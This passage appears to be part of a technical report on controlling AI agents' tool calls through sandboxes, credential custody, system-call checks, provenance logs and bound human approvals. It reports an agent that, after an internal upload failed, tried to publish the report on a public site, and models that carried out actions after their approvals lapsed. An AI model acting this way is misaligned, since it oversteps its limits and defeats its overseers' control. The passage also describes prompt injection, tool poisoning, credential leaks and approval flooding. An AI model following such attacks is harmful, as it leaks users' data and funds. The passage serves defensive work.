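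The recorded command is sometimes not the one that ran. Several layers of software repackage the text between the model and the program, and any of them can alter it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, examined 47,828 shell calls from real work sessions on Windows. With no attacker involved, Claude Code's shell tool altered 12.0 percent of the calls that carried code, escape sequences or long text. When the alteration affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error in 80.7 percent of cases. The trace doesn't show the change because it holds the text that the model sent. A method that judged failures from traces attributed 95.1 percent of them to the model, although the layers in between had caused more than half. Yang and colleagues built a repair that delivers the command in a form the faulty layer can't reinterpret, such as a file,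 and refuses the call if no such form exists.

### Doing without a shell

The easiest way to keep an agent from using a shell to bypass the tool interface is not to give it shell access. Ana's agent would lose little without it, but how much a coding agent would lose has to be measured.

Li tested a compromise called ShellPlan. It accepts only part of the shell's language and translates each command once into a typed plan, which lists the programs to run and their arguments. Fixed code compares the plan with specifications of what each program may do and, if it passes, starts the programs directly. No shell reads the text a second time, so the plan runs as checked. In a trial with ten models, none of 90 attacks succeeded, compared with 62 without any check. The agents completed 74 of 100 harmless tasks, compared with 93 without any check.

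The average combines very different completion rates. Six frontier models completed 56 of their 60 tasks under ShellPlan, including all 36 standard development tasks, while four smaller models completed only 18 of 40. A capable model can apparently rephrase a refused command in the permitted form, which suggests that restricting the interface will cause fewer failures as models improve.

An agent without a shell can still run arbitrary code if another tool will execute it. A seemingly narrow tool such as run_tests executes whatever code is in the project's tests, which a coding agent can usually edit. The company then has to limit what the running program can do, whichever tool started it.

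### A sandbox with one way out

A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system places on a process and on every process it starts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one for Claude Code's shell, built on existing features of Linux and macOS. Commands can write files only inside the project folder and can reach the network only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each destination against a list of approved domains. The limits also apply to scripts and subprocesses, so the agent can't avoid them by rewording a command. Steinder and Franke point to a precedent in cloud computing, where a proxy beside each service intercepts all its traffic, applies limits and emits traces without changing the service's code.

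The sandbox also reduces the number of decisions people have to make. Anthropic found that users approved about 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts and paid less attention as they saw more of them. Prompts fell by 84 percent with the sandbox in place.

A list of approved domains protects less than it seems to. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Its proxy had to allow traffic to Anthropic's servers because the product needs them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could supply hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account, and the proxy allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic concluded that approving a domain grants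 access to every function reachable through it, and changed the proxy to pass only requests that carry the session's own token. Similarly, if Ana's company approves the bank's domain, it approves everything the bank's website can do, unless the proxy also checks the content of each request.

Isolation causes other problems too. The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so any failure at start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's loop outside. It also moved out the local MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol, because some of them needed to reach databases on the user's computer and running them inside had made them harder to audit. Code that Claude writes is still confined, but those servers are now no more restricted than any other program the user installs,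 so each one needs its own entry in the inventory.

Companies' security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine either. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but admits this is not the same as live monitoring.

Sandboxes also tend to have exceptions. In Claude Code, a command that cannot run inside the sandbox goes through the ordinary permission process, where a tired user can approve it. An administrator who relies on the sandbox as a security gate has to change a setting so that a missing sandbox causes a hard failure. The established isolation software in Anthropic's products has held up well, and the files got out through a proxy that Anthropic had written itself. A company that builds its own mediator should expect most of its problems in that mediator too.

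### Keeping credentials away from the agent

The mediator can enforce its rules on what an agent does to other companies' systems by being the only component that holds the credentials for them. When Ana's agent requests a payment, the mediator checks the request before adding the bank credential and sending it on. If the agent reaches the bank another way, the bank rejects the request because it lacks the credential. This protection doesn't depend on predicting every command or closing every connection, so it gives an agent like Ana's more protection for the effort than any other option.

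Claude Cowork follows this pattern. The user's credentials stay in the host computer's keychain, and the virtual machine receives a one-session token with reduced powers, which Anthropic can revoke separately. Credentials within an agent's reach can leak, as an internal exercise in February 2026 showed. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine instructions but also told it to read a file of cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, the defences built into the model had nothing suspicious to detect. Anthropic judged that only limits on the environment would have prevented the leak, namely a block on the outgoing request and a file boundary around the credentials.

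Custody doesn't prevent effects that need no credential, such as deleting a local file, or stop the agent from using somebody else's key, as the upload to the attacker's account shows. The agent can also find credentials in data it is allowed to read, such as a password-reset link sent to Ana's mailbox. Somebody has to write and maintain a connection between the mediator and each service, and the mediator becomes a more attractive target because it holds all the keys.

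### Checking system calls with AgentBouncer

A coding agent may need to run unfamiliar programs on a machine with files worth protecting. These programs can act on files, processes or the network only through system calls to the kernel, so a mediator can check those calls.

Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, describe an attack that no check on tool calls could catch. An attacker offers the agent a tool called validate_patch, which supposedly checks that a proposed code change is well formed. It does, but it also silently deletes /etc/gshadow, the system file that holds group passwords and lists group administrators. The trace contains a sensible call and a correct result. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion but let the validation run, and the agent finished its task.

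AgentBouncer has the Linux kernel pause relevant system calls and pass them to a separate program, which decides whether to allow them. Each request specifies an operation, a resource and, for files, whether the access is a read or a write. AgentBouncer first looks for an earlier decision on the same request in the same run. It then checks a fixed profile of 60 permissions for ordinary needs, such as running standard system programs, followed by any folder-wide permissions granted earlier in the run. If nothing matches, a language model decides based on the user's task, the tool call, the agent's stated reason for the call and the request. The model must assess whether the access is necessary and safe, and the less necessary the access appears, the higher the required confidence that it is safe.

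Network connections need separate treatment because, at the level of system calls, installing a package and leaking a file can both look like an encrypted connection to some address. AgentBouncer blocks all outside connections except those to its own proxy, which decrypts web requests and gives the judge the full address and content. A refused request produces an ordinary permission error, which many programs can handle, and the agent receives a note explaining why.

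Joos and Pradel combined 85 attack goals with four delivery methods to make 340 attacks. In each attack, the agent was working on a real software issue from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks. The attacker either added an instruction to the task, supplied a malicious tool, planted a script on the machine and told the agent to run it, or hid code in the repository that ran along with the tests. The agent could run any shell command. Both the agent and AgentBouncer's judge used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

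| Defence | What it checks | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when not attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 99.41% | 71.47% |
| LlamaGuard-Prompt | The opening prompt | 84.12% | 75.29% |
| Drift | Each tool call, against a plan | 83.53% | 67.06% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool | Each tool call, for danger | 11.47% | 1.18% |
| AgentSpec | Each tool call, against fixed rules | 28.82% | 63.53% |
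| AgentSentinel | System events, after they happen | 33.82% | 76.47% |
| AgentBouncer | System calls, before they happen | 10.59% | 72.94% |

AgentBouncer cut the attack success rate from 99.41 to 10.59 percent. Completed tasks rose by only about one task in 85, which is best treated as no change. The defences that inspected only the trace did badly wherever the trace looked harmless. Drift let through every attack that used a malicious tool, a planted script or a poisoned repository. LlamaGuard-Tool came close to AgentBouncer's security, but only by blocking so many calls that the agent could hardly work.

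AgentSentinel's results show why timing and coverage matter. It monitors system events and kills the offending process, but in 24 attacks the full damage still occurred. It could not inspect the content of network requests, and it classified the connection to the attacker as safe in 32 of 100 network attacks, compared with 2 for AgentBouncer. Its list of monitored events also left out the killing of unrelated processes, an omission that an inventory of effects would have exposed, and so 16 of the 20 attacks that did this succeeded.

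The overhead was 47 seconds and $0.0036 per task, or 79 percent more time and 38 percent more money than the agent used alone. That is tolerable for an agent working unattended, but less so when a developer is waiting. An average task needed 28,167 decisions. The fixed profile settled 96.69 percent of them, stored decisions settled nearly all the rest, and only 7.8 reached the judge. Joos and Pradel calculate that if the judge had decided everything, its calls would have taken 25.5 hours and cost about $13 per task.

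The design trusts the user, the kernel, the installed system programs, the model provider and the agent's own harness. AgentBouncer runs outside the container where the tools execute, so an untrusted tool cannot switch it off. On a developer's own machine, the profile has to deny access to AgentBouncer.

AgentBouncer uses a language model as its judge, so it does not meet Anderson's condition that people be able to verify the whole mediator. Joos and Pradel claim no formal guarantee. AgentBouncer keeps tool outputs away from the judge, but an attacker can still influence the task description, the tool call and the agent's stated reason. Attacks succeeded 14.12 percent of the time when the task description included a false justification for them, compared with 7.06 percent when it did not.

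Most of the 36 successful attacks were steps that don't look clearly harmful on their own, such as reading a sensitive file and doing nothing with it. The judge also cannot see what a program writes to a file. In 5 of 20 attempts, it allowed malicious code into a start-up file that the user's shell runs automatically. Stored decisions caused two more failures. In one, the judge had approved a harmless read and extended the permission to a whole system directory.

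Without the judge, decisions are predictable but the agent can do very little. With the fixed profile alone, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 8.24 percent of its tasks because it couldn't write to the project. In practice, open-ended work therefore needs either a fallible judge or a profile that somebody adapts to each kind of job. Ana's company could write such a profile in an afternoon, since its agent works with the same few files every day.

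### Connecting the request with what ran

The tool-call log and the system-call log each lack information that the other has. The tool-call log shows that the agent called validate_patch to check its work, but not that a system file was deleted. The system-call log records the deletion among about 28,000 other events, but not why the agent started the program that deleted the file. An investigator needs to link the two logs to trace between any request and its effects in either direction.

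*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this without changing the agent. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. Some of these programs read the traffic between the agent and its model where the encryption library handles it as plain text. Others record system events such as starting a program, opening a file or making a connection. To match the two streams, AgentSight checks whether the agent's process started the one that acted, whether the action followed the model's reply within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether a file name, address or command from the reply reappears in the system call. A second language model then checks the combined trace for problems.

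In one trial, a hidden instruction on a web page led an agent that was building a program to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events, merged them into 37 and connected the page to the leak. The second model then flagged the attack. AgentSight slowed three kinds of programming work by an average of 2.9 percent. The evidence for its coverage comes from case studies, so it isn't known how many connections it would miss in general. AgentSight only observes, so it would have recorded the deletion of /etc/gshadow but not prevented it.

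Its clues fail when an effect is delayed. Suppose the agent writes a script and adds it to cron, the standard scheduler on Unix-like machines, to run every hour. Each time the script runs, its process descends from cron rather than from the agent, which may have exited by then, and the model's reply is far outside the half-second window. A search for matching text might find the script's name but couldn't prove that the agent wrote this version of the file. AgentBouncer also has trouble with delayed effects because it shuts down when the agent's run ends. Joos and Pradel accept that a step with a delayed effect may look safe when the judge evaluates it.

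*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) solves the problem of delay by marking files with the model exchange that produced them. For each new exchange with the model, the kernel-level code attaches a new label to the process involved. A process passes its label to any process it starts and any file it writes, and a process that later opens the file picks up the label. Labels also travel over local network connections. When cron opens its schedule and runs the script an hour later, both files still carry the label of the exchange that produced them.

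In one trial of this kind of attack, the delayed script opened a connection that gave an attacker control. AgentLoupe traced the attack back to the original request through 165 log entries. In another trial, one session planted an instruction in a file that a later session read and followed, and AgentLoupe's labels linked the two sessions. AgentLoupe's overhead was 4.5 percent for studying a code repository, 8.0 percent for writing code and 7.7 percent for compiling. AgentSight's was 4.5, 2.5 and 1.7 percent on the same tasks and machine.

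*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) follows effects through files in a similar way, with an overhead of 0.2 to 3.5 percent in its tests, but does not read the conversation with the model. It can show that a later process used a file from the agent's work, but it cannot lead an investigator back to the exchange with the model that led to it, as AgentLoupe can.

Labels can spread too far. If Ana's agent updates a shared address book, every program that opens it afterwards picks up the label, and soon much of the office's computer activity can appear to result from invoice 4821. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label with each independent prompt and recording a link to the old one. It also lets users set labels to expire. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that the risk remains. They tested only the two attacks and have not measured how often the labels create false connections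 or miss real ones.

The labels are also stored in one machine's kernel memory. If the agent uses a remote service to schedule next month's payment, the request carries no label, and the payment will happen on a computer that Ana's company cannot inspect. The company can check and record the outgoing request, but it can learn what happened afterwards only from records the service is willing to share.

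## Designing calls and checking them before they run

### How much one call should do

A call can go through the mediator and be logged, yet still leave a reviewer with little idea of what it did. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of an approval prompt for "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever code the file contains. Of the 290 problem reports in that study, 31 involved prompts that showed people a command instead of its effect on their files.

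Suppose Ana asks her agent to delete all draft invoices more than a year old, and there are 200 of them. With a shell, the agent could send one line: `find invoices -name "*draft*" -mtime +365 -delete`. A reviewer who knows the `find` program can see that this deletes files with "draft" in their names that nobody has changed for a year. The reviewer can't tell which files those are, or whether one of them is a misnamed signed contract. If the agent puts `-delete` before the conditions, the command deletes everything in the folder.

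Alternatively, the agent could write a short program that lists the invoices, picks out the old drafts and calls a delete tool for each one. If the mediator intercepts every call, the log will contain 200 records, each with an invoice number, and a reviewer can also read the program before it starts. But if the program runs as a single call to a code-execution tool, it is as hard to review as the shell command.

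The narrowest option is a typed tool, delete_draft, which takes one invoice number and rejects any invoice that isn't a draft. A reviewer needs no programming knowledge to understand the call, and the most damage a call can do is delete one draft. However, somebody has to build the tool, and the agent becomes slow. If the model requests one deletion at a time and takes one to thirty seconds per response, 200 deletions take between 3 and 100 minutes.

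For a job like this, I expect most companies to do best with a typed tool that accepts a list of invoice numbers but no wildcards. The mediator can check every number, and Ana can review the list once. A program is more useful when later steps depend on what earlier ones find, as long as each of its calls still goes through the mediator.

Users tend to choose convenience. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let shell commands run without a prompt. Many of those rules allowed any Python program, which in practice is nearly the same as allowing everything.

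### Sorting tools by effect

A company can let most lookups through and reserve stricter checks for calls that change or disclose something. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) sorts the 69 tools in the AgentDojo benchmark this way. Of these, 44 are local reads, which only look up the user's own mail, files, calendar, chats, travel or banking data. Another 24 write something or act on the outside world.

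The remaining tool, get_webpage, was an external read. It can leak data because the agent chooses the web address and can include data in it. For example, if an agent opens a page on an attacker's site with "balance=52000" at the end of the address, the attacker learns the balance. When Shavit exempted local reads from checking, no additional attacks reached a harmful step. Exempting get_webpage as well raised the attack success rate from 2.0 to 5.8 percent.

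For writes and outward actions, the company also needs to know whether it can repair a mistake, so Steinder and Franke's division of calls into reversible, compensable and irreversible is useful here. Ana's company might combine the two classifications as follows, with two extra tools for comparison.

| Tool | Kind of effect | If the call is wrong | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|
| search_mail, read_mail, lookup_payee | Local read | Nothing to undo | Allow and record |
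| get_webpage | External read | Irreversible, because the address has left the company | Check the address |
| save_draft | Write | Reversible | Allow and record |
| request_approval | Outward action | Wastes Ana's time | Limit how often |
| send_payment | Outward action | Compensable if the payee is honest | Hold until Ana approves |
| send_mail | Outward action | Irreversible | Check the recipient and the text |

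Backups can change a call's class. Deleting a database is reversible if a recent backup exists and somebody has tested restoring it.

Local reads also carry some risk because they can expose the model to malicious instructions in an email, or to confidential data that could later leak. Shavit acknowledges that the check would miss an attack that leaks data through reads alone.

The operator has to classify each tool, because its description comes from whoever wrote the tool. Microsoft explains that an MCP server sends the agent a list of tool names, descriptions and parameters, and that anyone can host a server. A malicious author can describe a tool as a lookup and have it send data elsewhere. The author can also hide instructions to the model in the description, an attack called tool poisoning. Honest authors can forget to mention side effects. Shavit classified AgentDojo's tools by reading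 their descriptions, which is reasonable for a benchmark but would have failed with validate_patch, the tool that secretly deleted a system file.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source mediator in public preview in April 2026, scans tool definitions for hidden instructions and for names that imitate well-known tools. Microsoft (2026) says a related preview package for .NET servers can block unsafe definitions before the server finishes starting. These scans examine only a definition's wording, so they can't establish what the tool's code does. An operator can get firmer assurance by running each "local read" tool with read-only access and no network connection. A false description then matters much less, because the tool can't write or send anything.

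### From request to result

Once the tools have classes, the mediator can handle each call in five steps. Some details below come from *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), which describes a gateway called ASU (Agent Step-Up), built to test how approvals fail.

1. **Validate the arguments.** The mediator compares the call with the tool's schema and refuses any argument the schema doesn't list. ASU accepts at most one amount per call and never adds amounts together, because an attacker could include an amount of 10,000 and a "total" of −10,000 to make a summing check come out at zero. It also converts arguments to a standard form, for instance by turning relative file paths into absolute ones, so that the rules and the tool can't interpret the same path differently. The Aegis mediator searches nested arguments down to 32 levels and treats a call as suspicious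 if there is more below.
2. **Apply the policy.** For send_payment, fixed code looks up the payee in the register, the matching approval and the total already paid that day. (Which rules a mediator can enforce at all depends on the limits described earlier.) Microsoft's toolkit refuses a call when a check crashes, but Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* warns that it allows every call if nobody has loaded a policy, while the dashboard may still show the agent as "governed".
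3. **Allow, refuse or hold.** A refused call should return an error to the agent, so that it can try something permitted or explain the problem to the user. When Aegis holds a call, it suspends the agent entirely and checks every two seconds for a reviewer's decision, with a limit of five minutes. Ana's lunch break is longer than that, so her company would need a longer limit or a second approver.
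4. **Execute the call.** The tool must receive the exact call that passed the checks. ASU stores that call and runs the stored copy, so the agent cannot swap in different arguments at the last moment.
5. **Check the result.** The mediator should find out whether the action happened and whether the response is safe to give to the model. Microsoft's toolkit inspects responses for malicious instructions and leaked data, but its log records only what the agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it. For a payment, the mediator could ask the bank for the transfer's status and compare the payee and amount with the approved ones.

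Step 3 leaves unclear what a refusal covers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that "you may not read my passwords file" differs from "do nothing that requires my password". An agent that receives the first message may reasonably look for another way to complete the task. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead, but an automated check stopped it. Rules about effects, such as "this report must not leave the company", apply to both attempts.

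### What the checks catch and what they block

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) reports a test of Aegis on 48 curated attacks and 500 harmless calls. Aegis compares the text in a call's arguments with 22 patterns in seven categories, including attempts to slip commands into a database query and references to password files. It blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged 6 of the harmless calls (1.2 percent). The median check took 8.3 milliseconds, and 1 percent of checks took longer than 23.1 milliseconds.

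At 1,000 calls a day, a rate of 1.2 percent means 12 false alarms, which would take a reviewer an hour to check at five minutes each. Because the estimate is based on only six alarms, the true number could plausibly be from about 5 to 26 a day. Real attacks are probably much rarer than false alarms. If one call in a thousand were an attack and Aegis caught it, 12 of every 13 alarms would still be false, and the reviewer would soon come to expect every alarm to be false.

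The average is also a poor guide for any particular company. All six false alarms came from legitimate database queries that resembled a common attack because they contained an OR condition. An agent that writes such queries all day would set off many more false alarms than average, while Ana's agent might set off hardly any because it writes none. Yuan and colleagues suggest making exceptions for specific tools.

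The perfect score on attacks deserves more caution. Yuan and colleagues took the 48 attacks from documented techniques, which a list of patterns is good at catching. The result doesn't show how Aegis would perform against a new technique, or against an attacker who keeps rewording a command until no pattern matches. Even if the 48 had been a random sample of real attacks, a perfect score would be compatible with a miss rate of about 6 percent. Aegis also intercepts calls inside the agent's client library, so it can't stop calls that take another route. Pattern matching would also miss a transfer of 1,840 euros to a thief, because the call contains no suspicious text.

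To catch that transfer, a mediator needs a description of what the task requires. Shavit's system has a language model write a plan once per task, before the agent reads any data. The plan lists the tools the request needs, any argument values the request specifies, and any order the calls must follow. The model receives only the user's request and the catalogue of tools, so instructions in a supplier's email cannot add anything to the plan. Ordinary code then compares each call with the plan, which takes a few millionths of a second.

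Shavit replayed recorded AgentDojo runs against this check. The full version cut successful attacks from 45.7 to 3.3 percent, but it flagged at least one call in 40 percent of harmless tasks. The table shows the results for the parts of the check separately. In the table, an attack counts as successful only if its first harmful step got through, which is why the figure for the full version is 2.0 percent instead of 3.3.

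| What the mediator checks | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks with a flagged call | Harmless tasks with a blocked call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.7% | – | – |
| Tools in the plan | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments | 4.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Tools, arguments and order | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Tools and arguments, local reads exempt | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |

The list of tools provides most of the protection. Checking the order of calls stops a few more attacks but nearly doubles the number of harmless tasks with a blocked call, which is a poor tradeoff. Exempting local reads is worthwhile because it roughly halves the number of blocked tasks without reducing security on this measure. Some false alarms are unavoidable with this method, because about 15 percent of harmless tasks needed a tool that the plan had left out.

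Shavit also tried sending flagged calls to a second model for review. This model receives the request, the plan and the earlier calls, but never the tools' outputs, which might contain an attacker's text. With local reads exempt and no check on order, it released 7 of 28 harmless calls and none of 226 harmful ones, taking about 3.6 seconds per call.

These figures probably overstate the benefit for a current agent. The replayed runs came from GPT-4o, an old model that is easily misled. When Shavit ran a live pilot with the newer GPT-5.2 and no defence, the agent followed the malicious instruction in none of 20 runs, so there was nothing for the check to prevent. Replaying also can't show how an agent would respond to a blocked call. A live agent might find another way to carry out the attack, or another way to complete the user's task, which the replay counts as failed whenever a call is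 blocked. AgentDojo's own tool filter, which has a model choose the relevant tools beforehand, let through 6.5 percent of attacks without reducing the number of tasks completed. I would therefore start with a short tool list and add further checks only where a mistake would be serious.

In Microsoft's own test of 60 prompts, an agent with only written safety instructions violated policy 26.67 percent of the time. Microsoft's toolkit relies on human-written rules and checks each call separately, so it misses harm from a series of permitted calls. Microsoft plans to add rules for sequences of calls but had not released them when it described the preview.

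### Calls that interfere with each other

Even permitted calls can go wrong if they run in the wrong order. Models often output several calls in one response. If Ana's agent issues one call to update the payee register and another to pay Norte Supplies, and both run at once, the payment may go to the old account.

*Metis* handles this by giving each permitted call one of four classes. "Safe" calls, such as most reads, run at the same time. "Queue" calls run one after another but may overlap with safe ones. An "exclusive" call waits for everything before it and runs alone, as the register update and the payment should. A "background" call returns a receipt immediately and continues on its own. *Metis* also settles every pending approval in a batch before any permitted call in it takes effect, so Ana sees all the calls that need her approval before any of the plan is carried out.

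Running every call one at a time would be simpler but slower. In 30 paired trials with the same five calls, the median batch took 14.1 milliseconds with the four classes and 26.0 milliseconds when Metis ran the calls sequentially.

Metis also returns a result for every call under the call's original identifier, including calls that were refused, cancelled or crashed. Results return in the order of the requests. If the whole program crashes partway through a call, Metis adds a note on restart that the call was interrupted. This keeps the history complete enough for the model to continue, but the note doesn't show whether the call took effect. An agent that retries an interrupted payment without first checking with the bank may pay twice.

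The tests simulated ten faults. In one, two calls shared an identifier, so their results could not be told apart by identifier. In another case, a restart left one of two such calls without its own result. A write that failed partway left its partial change in place because Metis cannot roll back external effects. The scheduling also depends on each tool declaring its behaviour correctly, so a tool that is labelled "safe" but makes undeclared writes can still interfere with others.

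The paper acknowledges that this evidence is limited. The timing results come from one computer and one artificial workload. In the permission test, Metis decided all ten hand-written cases correctly, without executing any of them. That doesn't establish that Metis makes a product safe, understands what users want, or works better than a competing system.

### Approving exactly one action

When a call needs a person's approval, the mediator has to ensure that the approval applies to the call that runs. Kodathala and colleagues propose that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval itself and the approval is tied to the exact action that runs. European payment rules similarly require banks to link the code a customer enters to the amount and the payee, so that changing either makes the code invalid.

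If the agent writes the text that Ana reads, she is approving the agent's description rather than the call itself. ASU generates the text from the call and puts the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted. In one test by Kodathala and colleagues, an agent had to email a report to the user's boss and secretly added a blind copy to an attacker. Fifteen language models acted as approvers. All of them approved the email when they read the agent's description, which left out the blind copy, and all of them refused when they read ASU's version, which named both recipients. Across the full set of attacks, the approvers caught 98 percent with ASU's text, up from 30 percent with the agent's. No people took part, so the experiment shows that ASU's text contained the necessary information, but not that Ana would notice it.

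*Agenra* (2026), a system for authorising agents' calls, lets each approval work only once, as does the state machine for the invoice rule. The call uses up the approval even if the tool fails. This is inconvenient when a transfer has failed, but a transfer that seems to have timed out may have gone through, so a second attempt ought to require a second approval.

Popular tools for building agents often lack these properties. Kodathala and colleagues could measure the link between approval and action in eight of the ten they examined. Three passed, one passed in part and four failed. In LangGraph and Agno, for instance, anyone with access to the paused run could change the arguments and resume it with a bare "approve". The strongest outside design they attacked was the approval protocol in Microsoft's toolkit, which rejects a call if any argument has changed and accepts each approval only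 once.

Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about reusing an earlier check also applies to approvals. Ana may withdraw her approval before the payment runs, or somebody may edit a script after she has approved running it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories from three agent products, all for flaws since fixed. In 12, the approval never covered the action that ran, and in the other 5, it remained in force after something it depended on had changed.

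The remedy is to check again when the action takes effect, and to check all the conditions together. Suppose Ana approves an invoice, Norte Supplies corrects it, and Ana approves the corrected version but then withdraws that second approval. A mediator that checked each condition separately would find an approval in force (the first) and an approval of the current version (the second), although neither approval meets both conditions. Santos-Grueiro's system therefore requires a single approval to satisfy every condition, and the service that makes the change verifies this in the same operation. The extra check added less than a millisecond on average.

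Relying on the agent to notice the change works less well. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, all five models usually went ahead with unauthorised actions if nobody told them of a change, even when they had a tool that would have revealed it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes rewriting the user's request to tell the agent to confirm the current state immediately before acting. This may help, but the agent can ignore the instruction.

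### People who approve without reading

Even a well-designed approval step offers no protection if the person clicks "yes" automatically. Users approved 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 figures. That rate alone is weak evidence of automatic approval, because most prompts were probably harmless. Yet users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

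Anthropic then tested attention to permission prompts directly with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier, which reviews calls in place of the user, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

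Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers had no work of their own at risk, so people guarding their own files might do better. But the testers' behaviour fits other findings. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described giving up on reviewing because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 reports involved automatic approval, which some users had switched on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

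Having a tired person review commands after an automated check adds little protection. The classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those. Together they would have stopped 89.6 percent of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0 percent for the classifier alone. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but this makes sense only if they receive few enough requests to read them.

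An attacker can exploit an approver's fatigue by making the agent ask for approval repeatedly. Kodathala and colleagues could measure whether seven agent-building tools limited the number of requests within a run, and none did. ASU does have limits, but flooding still succeeded against it 45 to 60 percent of the time with a simulated human approver.

Better screens help to some extent. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent had copied the raw invoice rows into the file it was about to send. The tool and the recipient were permitted, so the final request looked fine on its own.

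| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last screen stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Only 20 people saw each screen, so its advantage over the full log could be due to chance. The estimated reduction was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. People using the best screen still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, even though they had only 12 decisions to make.

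Ana's company should therefore have the mediator compare payees, amounts and account numbers, since software can repeat these checks without becoming less accurate. Ana should receive a request only after a payment passes them, with the supplier, amount and reason on one screen. She can then concentrate on whether the company actually owes Norte Supplies the money, which the mediator can't determine.

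## Deciding what the log must record

### Missing fields and undecidable rules

Suppose Ana's company forbids any payment without an earlier approval of the same payee and amount, and in January an accountant wants to check whether the company followed this rule last year. The log's 3,000 entries include every payment, but each entry contains only a time, the name of a tool and the word "success". The accountant can count the payments but can't check any of them against the rule.

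Nian and colleagues state this problem formally. Checking a log against a rule can show that the agent complied, show that it broke the rule, or leave the question unsettled. F is the set of fields needed to check the rule, and R is the set of fields found in at least one relevant record. For the approval rule, the relevant records are those of payments and approvals, and F includes the payee and amount in each, plus the order of the two events. An auditor can decide whether the agent complied only if F ⊆ R. It follows (Proposition 1) that if even one needed field is missing from every relevant record, nobody can settle the question from the log, however many events it contains.

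This result is nearly true by definition, and Nian and colleagues admit that it is not deep. It is also slightly too strict for rules with several parts. If the company also caps payments at 5,000 euros, a record of an 18,400-euro payment proves a violation even if the log doesn't record approvals. But the auditor needs every field to show that a payment complied.

A company has to choose the log's fields before the agent starts work, because if a field is missing from every record and left no trace elsewhere, no later analysis can recover it. It does this by working out what information is needed to check each of its rules. Checking a daily cap per payee requires the time, payee and amount of each payment call, and also its outcome, because refused payments shouldn't count towards the cap. Checking that account numbers come from the payee register requires the source of each account number.

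The proposition covers only rules that a program can check from recorded fields. Whether a message breaks a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer depends on what the message means, and Nian and colleagues leave open which rules of this kind could be checked from a log.

### A full record of one payment

Here is a record that would let the accountant check the payment of invoice 4821.

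| Field | Entry for send_payment | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Run and call | Run 317, call 5 | Which other records belong to this task? |
| Time | Requested 3 November 2026, 14:02:11; released 14:02:11; bank replied 14:02:13 | Did the approval come first, and was it recent? |
| Tool | send_payment, version 3.2 | Which code ran? |
| Arguments | Norte Supplies, account ending 7730, 184000 cents, EUR, invoice 4821 | What exactly did the agent request? |
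| Result | Bank accepted the transfer, reference 90417 | Did the payment happen? |
| Policy version | Payment rules, version 12 | Which rules applied that day? |
| Decision | Released; approval matches, daily total within the cap | Why did the mediator let it through? |
| Approval | Number 311, from Ana at 13:58, for Norte Supplies, 184000 cents, invoice 4821; first use | Who agreed, and to what? |
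| Delegation chain | Ana → payment agent → send_payment → the bank's transfer service | On whose behalf did the agent act? |
| Data sources | Account number from lookup_payee (call 3); amount and invoice number from an outside email (call 2) | Where did each value come from? |

The mediator saves its record before it releases the call, so it has to add the result in a second entry with the same run and call numbers. If the second entry is missing, the accountant knows to ask the bank what happened.

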